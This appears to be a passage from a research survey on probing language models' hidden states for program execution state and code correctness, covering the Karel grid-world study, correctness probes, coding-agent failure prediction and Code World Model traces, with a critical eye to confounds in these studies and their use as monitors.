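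In the most relevant code example, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a function that changes a dictionary while looping over it. A second model, trained to translate hidden states into phrases, produced "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed" from Haiku's hidden state just before the `return` line. Haiku's own continuation was only `return d`. Python raises a RuntimeError in this case, so the translation identified the problem but gave the wrong type of error. Either Haiku or the translating model could have made that mistake.

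## Program state in a model that is writing a program

The models in the previous experiments read finished code. A coding agent also writes code, and a monitor that reads its hidden states would ideally predict what the new lines will do. Jin and Rinard looked for this information in a small model they trained from scratch on a language simple enough that they could compute every program state exactly.

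### A robot on a grid

The language is a reduced version of Karel, which Stanford developed in the 1970s and still uses to teach programming. A program steers a robot around an 8-by-8 grid that contains obstacles and markers. The command `move` advances the robot one square unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it by 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on the robot's square. The language has no loops or branches, so a six-command program always runs for six steps.

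The training corpus consists of 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Five pairs of grids, written with one token per square, precede each program. Each pair shows a random starting grid and the same grid after the program has run. The 350-million-parameter model is trained only to predict the next token of this text. The corpus contains no grids from the middle of a run and no explanation of the commands.

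Jin and Rinard then gave the model 10,000 new sets of grid pairs and let it write the programs. A program counts as correct if it turns all five starting grids into their final grids, even if it differs from the program that produced them.

| Part of training | What the model writes | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| First half | Often the same program again and again | about 10% |
| Third quarter | Much more varied programs | rises from 10% to 25% |
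| Last quarter | Equally varied programs | rises from 25% to 92.4% |

At one point in the first half, the model answered every request with nine `pickMarker` commands.

### Reading the robot's position

About twenty times during training, the researchers saved the model's hidden states as it wrote each command and averaged them over the layers. They also ran the unfinished program on the five starting grids. They then trained probes to predict, from the averaged hidden state, the direction the robot faces, its position relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

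Each hidden state comes from the forward pass that produces a command, while the label describes the robot after that command. The probe therefore has to predict where `move` will take the robot before `move` appears in the text.

At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%. Neural network probes scored 79.1% with one hidden layer and 82.3% with two. Scores were erratic in the first half of training, when the model wrote so few different programs that a probe could learn them individually. They reached a low point in the third quarter and then rose together with the share of correct programs. In the second half of training, a straight-line fit between probe score and the share of correct programs accounts for 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe. This fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it rests on about ten snapshots and any two quantities that rise steadily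 during training will correlate.

After the first command, the linear probe got the robot's direction right 46.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the two-layer probe. One possible reason is that the model stores the five robots' starting directions and a single running total of turns, which would be enough because the robots all make the same turns. The two-layer probe would then be doing part of the tracking itself, by combining these into a current direction, which a linear probe can't do.

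### Changing what the commands mean

Taken further, this becomes the main objection to the experiment: the probe might run the whole program itself, from starting grids and a list of commands stored in the hidden state. This is why Jin and Rinard retrained their probes with new meanings for the commands. They used two sets of new meanings:

| Command in the text | Turns swapped | All reassigned |
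|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |

Suppose the robot starts facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and the model writes `turnRight`, `move`, `turnLeft`. The robot's state after each command depends on the meanings:

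| After | Original meanings | Turns swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | facing east, at the start | facing west, at the start | facing north, 1 square north |
| `move` | facing east, 1 square east | facing west, 1 square west | facing west, 1 square north |
| `turnLeft` | facing north, 1 square east | facing north, 1 square west | facing north, 1 square north |

If the hidden state contains only the starting grid and the three commands, a probe has to learn what five commands do regardless of which column it is trained on, so it should do about equally well on all three columns.

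If the hidden state instead contains "facing north, 1 square east", a probe for the original meanings can read this directly. A probe for the swapped turns has to mirror the position, which is fairly easy. A probe for the reassigned commands has a harder task, because the position and direction under the original meanings aren't always enough to work out the new ones. For example, if the fourth command is `pickMarker` or `putMarker`, the robot's position and direction stay the same under the original meanings, but under the reassigned meanings one command turns it right and the other turns it left. Accuracy should therefore fall slightly with swapped turns and more sharply with reassigned commands.

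| Probe | Original (%) | Turns swapped (%) | All reassigned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores fall in the predicted order, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a record of the text. But the two-layer probe reached 76.1% even with meanings the model had never encountered, so a high score from a flexible probe is poor evidence that the model tracks program state.

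### What the control leaves unexplained

The prompt also contains the final grids, which follow the original meanings. In the example, the final grid shows the robot one square east of its start and facing north, which is its state after the third command under the original meanings. A hidden state that held only the list of commands and a copy of the final grid would therefore give the original meanings an advantage, even if the model did not track the robot's state.

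An additional test in the same study removes this hint. The researchers replaced the final grids with empty ones and made the model follow randomly generated programs instead of writing its own. They then probed for the state after the last command the model had read:

| Probe | Original (%) | Turns swapped (%) | All reassigned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60.5 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| One hidden layer | 79.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 |
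| Two hidden layers | 82.5 | 82.4 | 77.7 |

In a follow-up study, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) acknowledge that the first control was confounded. They repeated it with random programs and a hidden final state, and again found a gap overall but almost no difference when they swapped only left and right.

That null result only slightly weakens the case for tracking, because mirroring a path is easy and both hypotheses allow a small gap there. But the case now depends on the reassigned commands, which may simply be harder to follow, as the follow-up also acknowledges. Four of the five reassigned commands turn the robot, compared with two of the five original ones, so a probe that worked through a list of commands would have more changes to keep up with.

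The best evidence that the reassigned commands were not merely harder is that the gap grew during training. It was close to zero in the third quarter, when the model was already writing varied programs, and became positive in the last. It still grew in step with the share of correct programs when the final grids were blanked out. If difficulty were the only cause, the gap should have appeared as soon as the programs became varied, although all the probes did poorly at that stage, which may have hidden it. The model probably learned to represent something closer to the robot's state than to a list of commands, but it is unclear how much of the 82.3% this accounts for.

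Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model recalls states from its training data. Every training program has at least six commands, so the training data never shows the grid after only the first few. Probes could still read these early states. The two-layer probe's accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one command to 62.9% after eight, which they interpret as errors building up during execution. But a probe that ran the program itself would also make more errors on longer lists of commands.

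### States of commands not yet written

The researchers also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two commands further ahead. For comparison, they calculated how accurate always predicting the robot's true current state would be.

| Method | Current state (%) | One command later (%) | Two commands later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
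| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Assume no change | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the two-layer probe beats the simple assumption, by 1.7 points, and only at two commands ahead. Jin and Rinard point out that the probes' accuracy also falls more slowly than the assumption's, so the probes can't be relying on the current state alone. They conclude that the model encodes what it intends to write.

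The final grids could also explain this result. When the model is about to write the first command of the three-command example, the state two commands later is the final state, which is already in the prompt. A probe could read where the robot has to end up even if the model had not yet chosen any commands.

The probes did worse, especially on current and future states, when the model had to follow the randomly generated program instead of choosing its own commands, even though the grids in the prompt were the same. This suggests that some of the information concerns the particular commands the model was going to write, and not only the final grids.

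*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if a hidden state encodes a later token and that encoding influences what the model writes before reaching the token. This standard is stricter than that of the grid-world study, which tests only for encoding.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) gives evidence of influence in real programming languages, though the copied hidden state carries a strategy for the program rather than the values its variables will have. Researchers took the state from just before a model starts writing and copied it into another run. This could transfer a way of solving the problem from one language to another, and in one case the model wrote a Java loop in the style of Haskell. Probes on real coding agents also find signals about future edits, up to 25 steps ahead in *Latent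 Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*.

### Does the model use the robot's position?

Jin and Rinard read the model's hidden states but did not change them. Rinard said in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that their "experiments are not designed to answer" whether the model uses its representation to solve the task.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) ran the missing kind of test on a similar model, which was trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan and writes routes one move at a time. The researchers edited the model's hidden state to place the taxi at an intersection next to its destination, then checked whether the next move would reach the destination from there. It did so in at least one test case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. One success per intersection is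 a lenient standard, but the result shows that the encoded position can determine the next move.

They also inserted an intersection into the hidden state and gave the model a move. For 76.6% of streets, the signal that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. Erasing the model's record of earlier positions made its current position harder to read, while erasing the earlier moves did not. The model therefore appears to update a running position instead of replaying the list of moves. Jin and Rinard's control was meant to distinguish between these two possibilities.

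A taxi route is much like a Karel program without markers, so the taxi result makes it more plausible that the grid-world model uses its state too. However, the taxi model can learn each intersection during training because the map of Manhattan never changes, whereas every Karel grid is new. Training can also affect how much a model relies on such a representation. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), researchers overwrote the encoded state of a Rubik's cube, and models explicitly trained to predict cube states chose a next move that suited the new state more often than other models did.

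### From a grid to Python

A Karel robot has at most 256 combinations of square and direction. Markers are the closest thing Karel has to variables that a program can update, but the probes did not test whether the model tracks them. The programs have no loops, so each executed command gets its own forward pass. In Python, a model may write a loop in a few dozen tokens, and the loop may run for thousands of steps. The prompt for Jin and Rinard's model always contains five concrete inputs, but a programmer often writes a function before any input exists, and then there is no single program state to track.

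In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) looked for computed values in four coding models reading ordinary Python. They ran solutions to two standard sets of programming problems, recorded a variable's final value and trained probes to find it in each model. None of the four probes clearly beat picking at random from the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time because many final values also appear there. For three of the models, the probes did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as random guessing. On CRUXEval, the probes recovered the given input much more easily than the computed output.

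These results don't show that the models lack the computed values, because the study focuses on wrong answers, and CRUXEval provided only 7 to 12 per model. In a separate test with Python programs whose answer did not appear in the prompt, probes on six models recovered the correct value far more often than chance, even when the model answered wrongly. The probes added little for a monitor, though, because they never outperformed the models' own scores for the possible answers, and the correct value was often the model's second choice.

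## Signals of correctness in coding models and agents

Most studies of models that write real code look for signals of whether the code is correct, meaning that it passes its tests, which is a simpler target than the values of variables. Correctness takes only one label per program, and a monitor could use the prediction directly. However, correctness also correlates with many things besides the program's execution, such as how hard the task is, who wrote the code and how much of the work is done. A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting any of these.

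### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same task

Suppose a function has to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from 0. A language model wrote a loop equivalent to the first version below, which checks the wrong positions, and the second version is correct.

```python
# incorrect
total = 0
for i in range(1, len(nums), 2):
    if nums[i] % 2 == 1:
        total = total + nums[i]

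# correct
total = sum(n for i, n in enumerate(nums) if i % 2 == 0 and n % 2 == 1)
```

For the list `[5, 8, 7, 1]`, the first version gives 1 and the second gives 12. CodeLlama 7B, a small coding model, assigns a higher probability to the incorrect version. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) tested whether hidden states indicate correctness better than these probabilities do.

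Researchers gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a task and one solution, and saved the hidden state at the last token. For each task, they subtracted the state for an incorrect solution from the state for a correct one. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction *v* along which these differences vary most. A new solution with hidden state *h* gets the score *h* · *v*, which can be computed without running the solution.

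In the main test, each task had four solutions, one of them correct. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call external libraries, the correct solution got the highest score in 50% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model. Guessing would identify it in about 25%. Asking the models how confident they were in each solution identified it in at most 41%, and choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability did so in only 5% to 6%.

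A result so far below chance points to a problem with the test. The correct option is always the benchmark's reference solution, while the three incorrect ones come from other language models. The tested models evidently distinguish the reference solutions from the generated ones, so a direction fitted on such pairs could separate code by its source instead of by whether it works.

A second experiment removes this difference. Each model wrote ten solutions per task, and the researchers checked how often the top-ranked one passed the tests. They also tried a direction fitted on a small synthetic set, in which a single model had written both the correct and the incorrect solutions. The table gives the percentage of BigCodeBench tasks for which the chosen solution worked:

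| Model | Random choice | Direction from BigCodeBench pairs | Direction from synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.7 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| OpenCoder 8B | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.4 |

The direction from BigCodeBench pairs did worse than a random choice for all four models. The differences were only a handful of the 367 tasks, but the advantage seen in the main test did not appear here. Results were better on HumanEval, a set of 164 easier problems, where the synthetic direction raised Qwen's score from 64.5% to 85.1%, although choosing by probability alone gave 80.2%.

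Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt, token position, training pairs and method of computing the direction. No combination was always best. The best one for BigCodeBench averaged the hidden states over the whole solution and reached 71% to 77% accuracy, but on HumanEval the last token worked better. On BigCodeBench, the choice of training pairs mattered most. Average accuracy was 52% with pairs from the benchmark itself, 35% with pairs from another benchmark and 22% with synthetic pairs.

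The researchers also built pairs of programs that differ in a single fault. They made small edits to reference solutions, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement, and kept the edits that made the tests fail. If irrelevant differences had made the earlier directions less accurate, these pairs should have produced a better one. On BigCodeBench, the new direction separated unseen pairs of the same kind with 83.3% accuracy, but it picked the correct solution out of four only 19.6% of the time. Using the benchmark's own solutions to help choose the layer raised this to 32.9%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a solution from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt.

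The origin of the code could also explain this drop. Both versions in a single-fault pair descend from the reference solution, so a direction fitted on them can't learn to recognize reference solutions. However, accuracy stayed at 19.0% when the researchers added faulty versions that a language model had rewritten, which counts against this explanation because the rewriting brings back some difference in origin. On HumanEval, the single-fault direction also kept most of its accuracy (47.6%, compared with 52.8% for ordinary pairs). The probes probably pick up something about correctness, but how much depends heavily on the benchmark. Ribeiro and Devanbu leave open whether this signal reflects the logic of the code or surface patterns that tend to go with working code.

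### An alarm that nearly always rings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched for individual features that indicate correctness. They applied publicly available sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B, a small general-purpose model that solved 29.9% of a set of beginner Python problems. They read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

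Tahimic and Cheng's best feature for flagging errors caught 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of its flags were right. Flagging every solution would work about as well. It would catch all the failures and be right about 70.1% of the time, because that is how often the model's solutions fail. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of failures caught and the share of flags that were right, is 0.821 for the feature and 0.824 for flagging everything. Tahimic and Cheng call the feature reliable, but its AUC was only about 0.6, and flagging everything would score 0.5.

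Tahimic and Cheng also tried to improve the code by steering the model, which means adding another feature's direction to its hidden states while it was writing. This fixed 4.04% of the incorrect solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 problems, steering would fix about 28 solutions and break about 44. They therefore suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error. This would change little, because the alarm flags about 98% of all problems, including nearly all of those the model would have solved.

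Changing the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering direction into its hidden states made 83.6% of the correct solutions fail, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. Working functions turned into comments or empty strings. The direction mainly makes spaces, tabs and comment symbols more likely, so it seems necessary for producing code at all. The failures therefore don't show that the direction represents correctness.

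### Predicting success before the first token

A probe on a whole hidden state predicts correctness much better than a single feature at this early point. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), Qwen3-4B attempted 444 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and solved 40.1% on the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which problems the model would solve, with an AUC of 0.881.

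Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each number in the hidden state from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842.

The probe can't be reading a simulation of the program, because the model hasn't written the program yet. When a model samples its tokens at random, it may write a working program in one attempt and a faulty one in the next, starting from the same hidden state at the end of the prompt. That state can contain the model's chance of success on the task, but not which attempts will succeed. The model may already have settled on an approach, as the experiments that copied strategies between programming languages suggest, but choosing an approach does not amount to executing code.

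Task difficulty is the simplest explanation. The 444 tasks include easy, medium and hard ones. If there were equal numbers of each, and the model solved 80%, 35% and 5% of them (40% overall), a rule that used only each task's difficulty level would have an AUC of about 0.85. These rates are invented, but they show that difficulty could produce a result of this size. Removing the effect of prompt length doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, because a short problem can be hard.

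A probe can probably detect how difficult a question is. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes two studies from 2025 that estimated a question's difficulty from a model's hidden states or attention patterns. Outside code, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with simple features of the prompt, including the category of question. Compared with those features, the hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points.

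The probe may also be detecting other properties of the task, such as whether it resembles the model's training data or needs a long solution. Solution length matters because Di Cicco cut off answers after 1,024 tokens. Scoring the probe separately on the easy, medium and hard tasks would show how much of the 0.881 remains when difficulty is roughly constant.

### Reading the state of a repository

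A coding agent repeatedly edits existing code, so its hidden states could in principle track whether the current version works. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* tests this with two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require changes to real repositories. The models made up to ten attempts per task, for a total of 22,714 runs with medians of 52 steps and 36,000 tokens.

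The researchers saved the repository after every edit and ran the benchmark's tests on each version. They also saved the hidden states at every fifth token the agent generated, 22.4 million in all, and labelled each with four yes-or-no properties of the code at that moment. Linear probes then had to read these properties in runs on tasks they had not seen during training. The table shows the AUC at the best of five layers:

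| Property of the current code | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, but this control can't rule out that probes trained on the real labels detect problem difficulty rather than correctness, because shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and the labels.

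The first row shows how a probe can succeed without the model tracking the program. For Laguna on SWE-bench Pro, a probe on the first layer already scores 0.76, close to the best score of 0.78. One layer can't do much computation, so the probe probably detects something obvious, such as the programming language. SWE-bench Pro contains several languages, and a little over half of its examples are labeled as compiling, compared with more than 92% in SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python. A probe trained on one benchmark and tested on the other falls close to chance on this property.

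Predicting whether the tests pass looks more interesting, because probes on the first layer score only 0.59 to 0.66 and scores peak in the middle layers. Most of the signal also carries over between benchmarks. On the benchmark they were not trained on, probes for Qwen reach 0.77 to 0.78 and probes for Laguna reach 0.65 to 0.67, so they can't rely only on cues specific to one benchmark. But they could be picking up difficulty, which would also carry over if the model represents it the same way for both benchmarks.

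An even simpler cue is whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, every hidden state gets the label of the original code. That code fails the tests, because the task is to make them pass. By definition, it also hasn't reduced the number of failing tests or broken a test that used to pass. Suppose half of an agent's tokens come before its first edit, and the code passes at half of the remaining tokens. A probe that detected only whether an edit had taken place would have an AUC of 0.83. The real proportions vary and the study doesn't measure this effect, so it is hard to say how much of the score for predicting whether the tests pass reflects knowledge of the code.

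### Does the agent look 25 steps ahead?

The study's more surprising claim concerns code the agent has not written yet. The researchers trained a separate probe for each distance from 0 to 50 steps, which had to predict whether the code would pass its tests that many steps later. For Laguna, the approximate AUC at the best layer was:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
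| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The researchers call the distance over which prediction works the agent's latent programming horizon, and put it at roughly 25 steps. They left out the last 50 steps of each run so that they could compare the same hidden states at every distance. Runs were capped at 100 steps, so these figures cover at most the first 50 steps of a run. The same downward trend appeared when they looked only 15 steps ahead, which let them keep nearly all the runs.

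Predicting the code's status several steps ahead often requires no look-ahead, because the code usually stays the same over those steps. The median run has only two edits in 52 steps. Unlike Jin and Rinard's grid-world study, the agent study doesn't compare its probes with a baseline that assumes nothing changes, so we can't tell how often they correctly predicted a change.

The agent may also have already seen whether its code works, because it runs tests along the way and their output stays in its context. After a line such as "3 failed, 41 passed", a probe can predict that the current code is wrong even if the model hasn't simulated anything. The benchmark's tests may differ from the ones the agent runs, but the results will usually be related. The test output should become less informative as the agent makes further edits to the code it tested. A classifier given only the transcript would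 show how much of the probe's score comes from such text.

The contribution of task difficulty shouldn't fade with distance, because a task is as hard at step 50 as it was at step 1. A plan for particular edits, however, should become less informative the further ahead we look. The weak signal hardly changes between 25 and 50 steps ahead, so it is more likely to come from the task's difficulty than from a plan.

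The same reasoning limits how much difficulty can explain. If difficulty accounted for all of the 0.77 AUC on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC should have stayed near 0.77 instead of falling to 0.52. Most of the signal in these runs must come from something that changes during a run. It could be a real representation of the code, but it could also be the latest test output or the fact that the agent has started editing. A signal from editing would fade too, since more and more runs include an edit as we look further ahead. Difficulty may matter more in the full set of runs, because keeping only long runs probably removes many easy tasks.

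### Comparing attempts at the same task

The most direct way to control for difficulty is to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in several collections of runs, including the SWE-bench Verified runs from the look-ahead study.

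Two tasks from Django, a Python web framework, illustrate the problem. An agent solved the first in nine of ten attempts and the second in only one of ten. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. Across both tasks, the ten failures and ten successes form 100 failure-success pairs. The failure has the higher risk in 81 pairs, the success has the higher risk in one, and the other 18 are ties between attempts at the same task. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.90, even though the predictor uses only the task and no information about the attempt itself.

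In general, the AUC over all runs is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{same task}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{different tasks}}$$

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs attempt the same task, which is 0.00068 for Laguna. A monitor that perfectly separated failures from successes within each task would therefore raise the overall AUC by only 0.0003 compared with one that ranked runs at random within each task.

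On 80,036 runs from another agent, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate in its other attempts at the same task scored 0.945 overall and, by construction, 0.50 within tasks. The researchers also cite a model that predicts success on SWE-bench Verified from static features of the task, which reached an AUC of 0.841 without using an agent's internal states.

They then trained linear probes on hidden states from the Laguna and Qwen runs, taken after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, to predict whether the run would fail. Within tasks, the average AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. The Laguna data were probably sufficient to detect an AUC of about 0.554 or higher, so a strong early signal is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. The repository could be identified almost perfectly from the same hidden states.

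This is a reason for caution about high scores from the start of a run. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.81 and 0.86 for predicting failure after one round of TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early results may reflect differences between tasks.

But their result doesn't refute the look-ahead claim. They predicted how the whole run would end using hidden states from the tenth turn or earlier. The median run on SWE-bench Verified lasts 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen, so the end is usually more than 25 steps away, and the look-ahead study also found little signal at that distance.

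Information about the particular attempt seems to appear later in the run. In runs by three weaker Llama models, predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour improved from a within-task AUC of 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For Laguna and Qwen, such predictors reached 0.656 when given the whole run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) describes a similar trend in agents' stated confidence, which predicts the outcome poorly at first and much better near the end. A monitor meant to stop failing runs early would need a far higher AUC. In replays of Laguna's runs, stopping early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

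### What would count as looking ahead

Controlling for the task is necessary but not enough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to the same non-coding questions. In one set, a probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs. In a second set, it did so in 76% of pairs where the incorrect answer committed to a result first, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may have been measuring how close the model was to finishing. The choice of what to hold constant can also reverse a finding. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that whether longer runs are a sign of failure depends on controlling for the agent or for the task.

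A fair test of look-ahead would take two attempts at the same task, both with code that currently fails, where the next edit fixes the code in one attempt and not in the other. The attempts should also match in other ways:

| What the two attempts have in common | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The task | Difficulty, repository and programming language |
| Steps and edits so far | How far the work has got |
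| Whether the code currently passes | A future label that only repeats the current one |
| The latest test output | Results the agent has already read |

If a probe still gave the attempt with the successful edit a higher score, the hidden state would contain information about an edit that doesn't exist yet. That would be evidence of planning, but not necessarily of simulation. An agent that has just found the faulty line is more likely to fix it, and a probe could detect that even if the model never works out what the new code will do. The look-ahead study leaves to future work whether the agent relies on this information.

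Much of the data for such a test already exists. Laguna has both successful and failed attempts on 203 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen has both on 174.

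## Models trained to predict execution step by step

Coding models learn mostly from source code, which rarely shows what the variables contain during a run. A developer can supply this information by running many programs, recording the state at every line and training a model to predict the records. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team did this on a large scale for Code World Model (CWM), an open model with 32 billion parameters described in *CWM* (2025). A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action.

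The team collected execution traces from three kinds of Python code. The largest set covers more than 120 million functions from online sources, with inputs partly from automated random testing and partly from another language model. The second covers correct and incorrect solutions to contest problems, and the third covers the tests of more than 21,000 repositories. A Qwen model also rewrote many traces as step-by-step descriptions in English, adding 75 million examples.

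These traces record only local variables, so they omit global variables and anything a program does outside its own memory, such as deleting a file. Another dataset partly fills this gap with three million records of coding agents working in repositories. CWM learned from these records to predict both the agents' commands and what those commands returned.

### One trace, line by line

One of CWM's example programs is equivalent to this function, called as `grow(1, 3)`:

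```python
def grow(start, rounds):
    total = start
    for i in range(rounds):
        total = total + total * i
    return total
```

The trace alternates between states and lines of code. Each state lists the local variables, with a placeholder for any value that hasn't changed. The table leaves the placeholders out:

| New values | Line about to run |
|---|---|
| start = 1, rounds = 3 | `def grow(start, rounds):` |
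| – | `total = start` |
| total = 1 | `for i in range(rounds):` |
| i = 0 | `total = total + total * i` |
| – | `for i in range(rounds):` |
| i = 1 | `total = total + total * i` |
| total = 2 | `for i in range(rounds):` |
| i = 2 | `total = total + total * i` |
| total = 6 | `for i in range(rounds):` |
| – | `return total` |

The function then returns 6. For each row, the model has to work out what the previous line did and choose the line that runs next. To write `total = 2`, it has to find `i = 1` one row up and `total = 1` four rows up, and calculate 1 + 1 × 1. A longer run needs more rows, but the work per row stays about the same.

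On CRUXEval, CWM predicted 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines exactly, and got 88% of the final outputs right. These traces average about 20 rows, judging by their length in tokens. If errors were independent across rows, only about half of the traces would have no wrong states. The much higher score for outputs suggests that errors cluster, as they would if one wrong value caused errors in the rows after it.

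### Better predictions without a better agent

To measure what the traces contribute, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters and added one kind of data at a time during the last trillion of 7 trillion tokens:

| Data added | CRUXEval outputs correct (%) | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 14.6 |
| Records of code changes on GitHub | 44.6 | 18.6 |
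| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, plus agent records | 74.5 | 22.1 |

The traces raised the CRUXEval score by 29 points but did not improve the agent's score. The agent attempted each of the 500 tasks once, which gives a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit but not one close to the gain on CRUXEval.

One likely reason is that an agent on SWE-bench can run tests, so it gains little from predicting their results. Another is that the agent also has to find the right file and use its tools correctly, which traces of local variables don't teach. An early version of the 32-billion-parameter model made so many format errors that it solved hardly any SWE-bench tasks until the team trained it on successful agent runs. A third possibility is that the model can trace a program when asked but doesn't do so while it edits code.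 The agent records added 3.7 points, but they teach the model to act as well as to predict, so it's unclear which of the two helped.

By contrast, the later *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports gains from training models to predict how terminals, repositories, websites and other environments respond to an agent. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train a model only to predict these responses, one at a time. Its score as an agent then rose from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

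This training covered the outputs of commands that agents actually use, and the model reasoned in text before each prediction, much as an agent reasons before it acts. When the model wrote down what it expected during terminal tasks, it was right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. However, the same amount of reinforcement learning on some other task might also have improved its accuracy, and this comparison doesn't test that.

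### Where the traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined CWM's errors on CRUXEval and on 723 cases from HumanEval, with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. On CRUXEval, 14.2% of the answers were wrong and 0.8% of the traces ran out of tokens. On HumanEval, 4.5% of the answers were wrong and 4.1% of the traces ran out of tokens, so nearly half of the HumanEval failures were unfinished traces.

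A trace can easily reach the 8,000-token limit, which covers roughly 350 rows at the CRUXEval average of about 23 tokens per row. The 1,002-iteration loop from Chen and colleagues' benchmark executes five lines per iteration, so its trace would take about 115,000 tokens, close to the 131,000 that CWM can handle. A model that reasons in English can skip most of these steps by finding a formula for the loop's result.

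An unfinished trace doesn't always mean a long run, however. One of the programs that exhausted the budget contains this loop:

```python
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

The loop runs over `numbers[index:]`, which Python copies before the loop starts, so it stops at the end of the copy and the correct result is a list of three numbers. Rahmani mistakenly describes it as an infinite loop over a growing list. CWM probably ran out of tokens because it simulated the loop incorrectly.

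Strings make up 46% of the expected outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of those predicted incorrectly. Many of the errors involve Python's built-in string methods, including `rstrip`, which GPT-4 applied in the wrong order in an earlier example. Rahmani attributes these errors to how text is cut into tokens. The characters `-.` form a single token on their own, but the string `a-.-.b` is cut into tokens that don't include it, so a model that has to split the string at `-.` can't simply look for a matching token.

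To separate the type of value from the structure of the program, Rahmani tested nested function calls. With five nested calls on values other than strings, such as numbers, lists and dictionaries, CWM made no mistakes in 70 tests. With strings, accuracy fell quickly:

| Nested string functions | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 58 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 5 | 25 |

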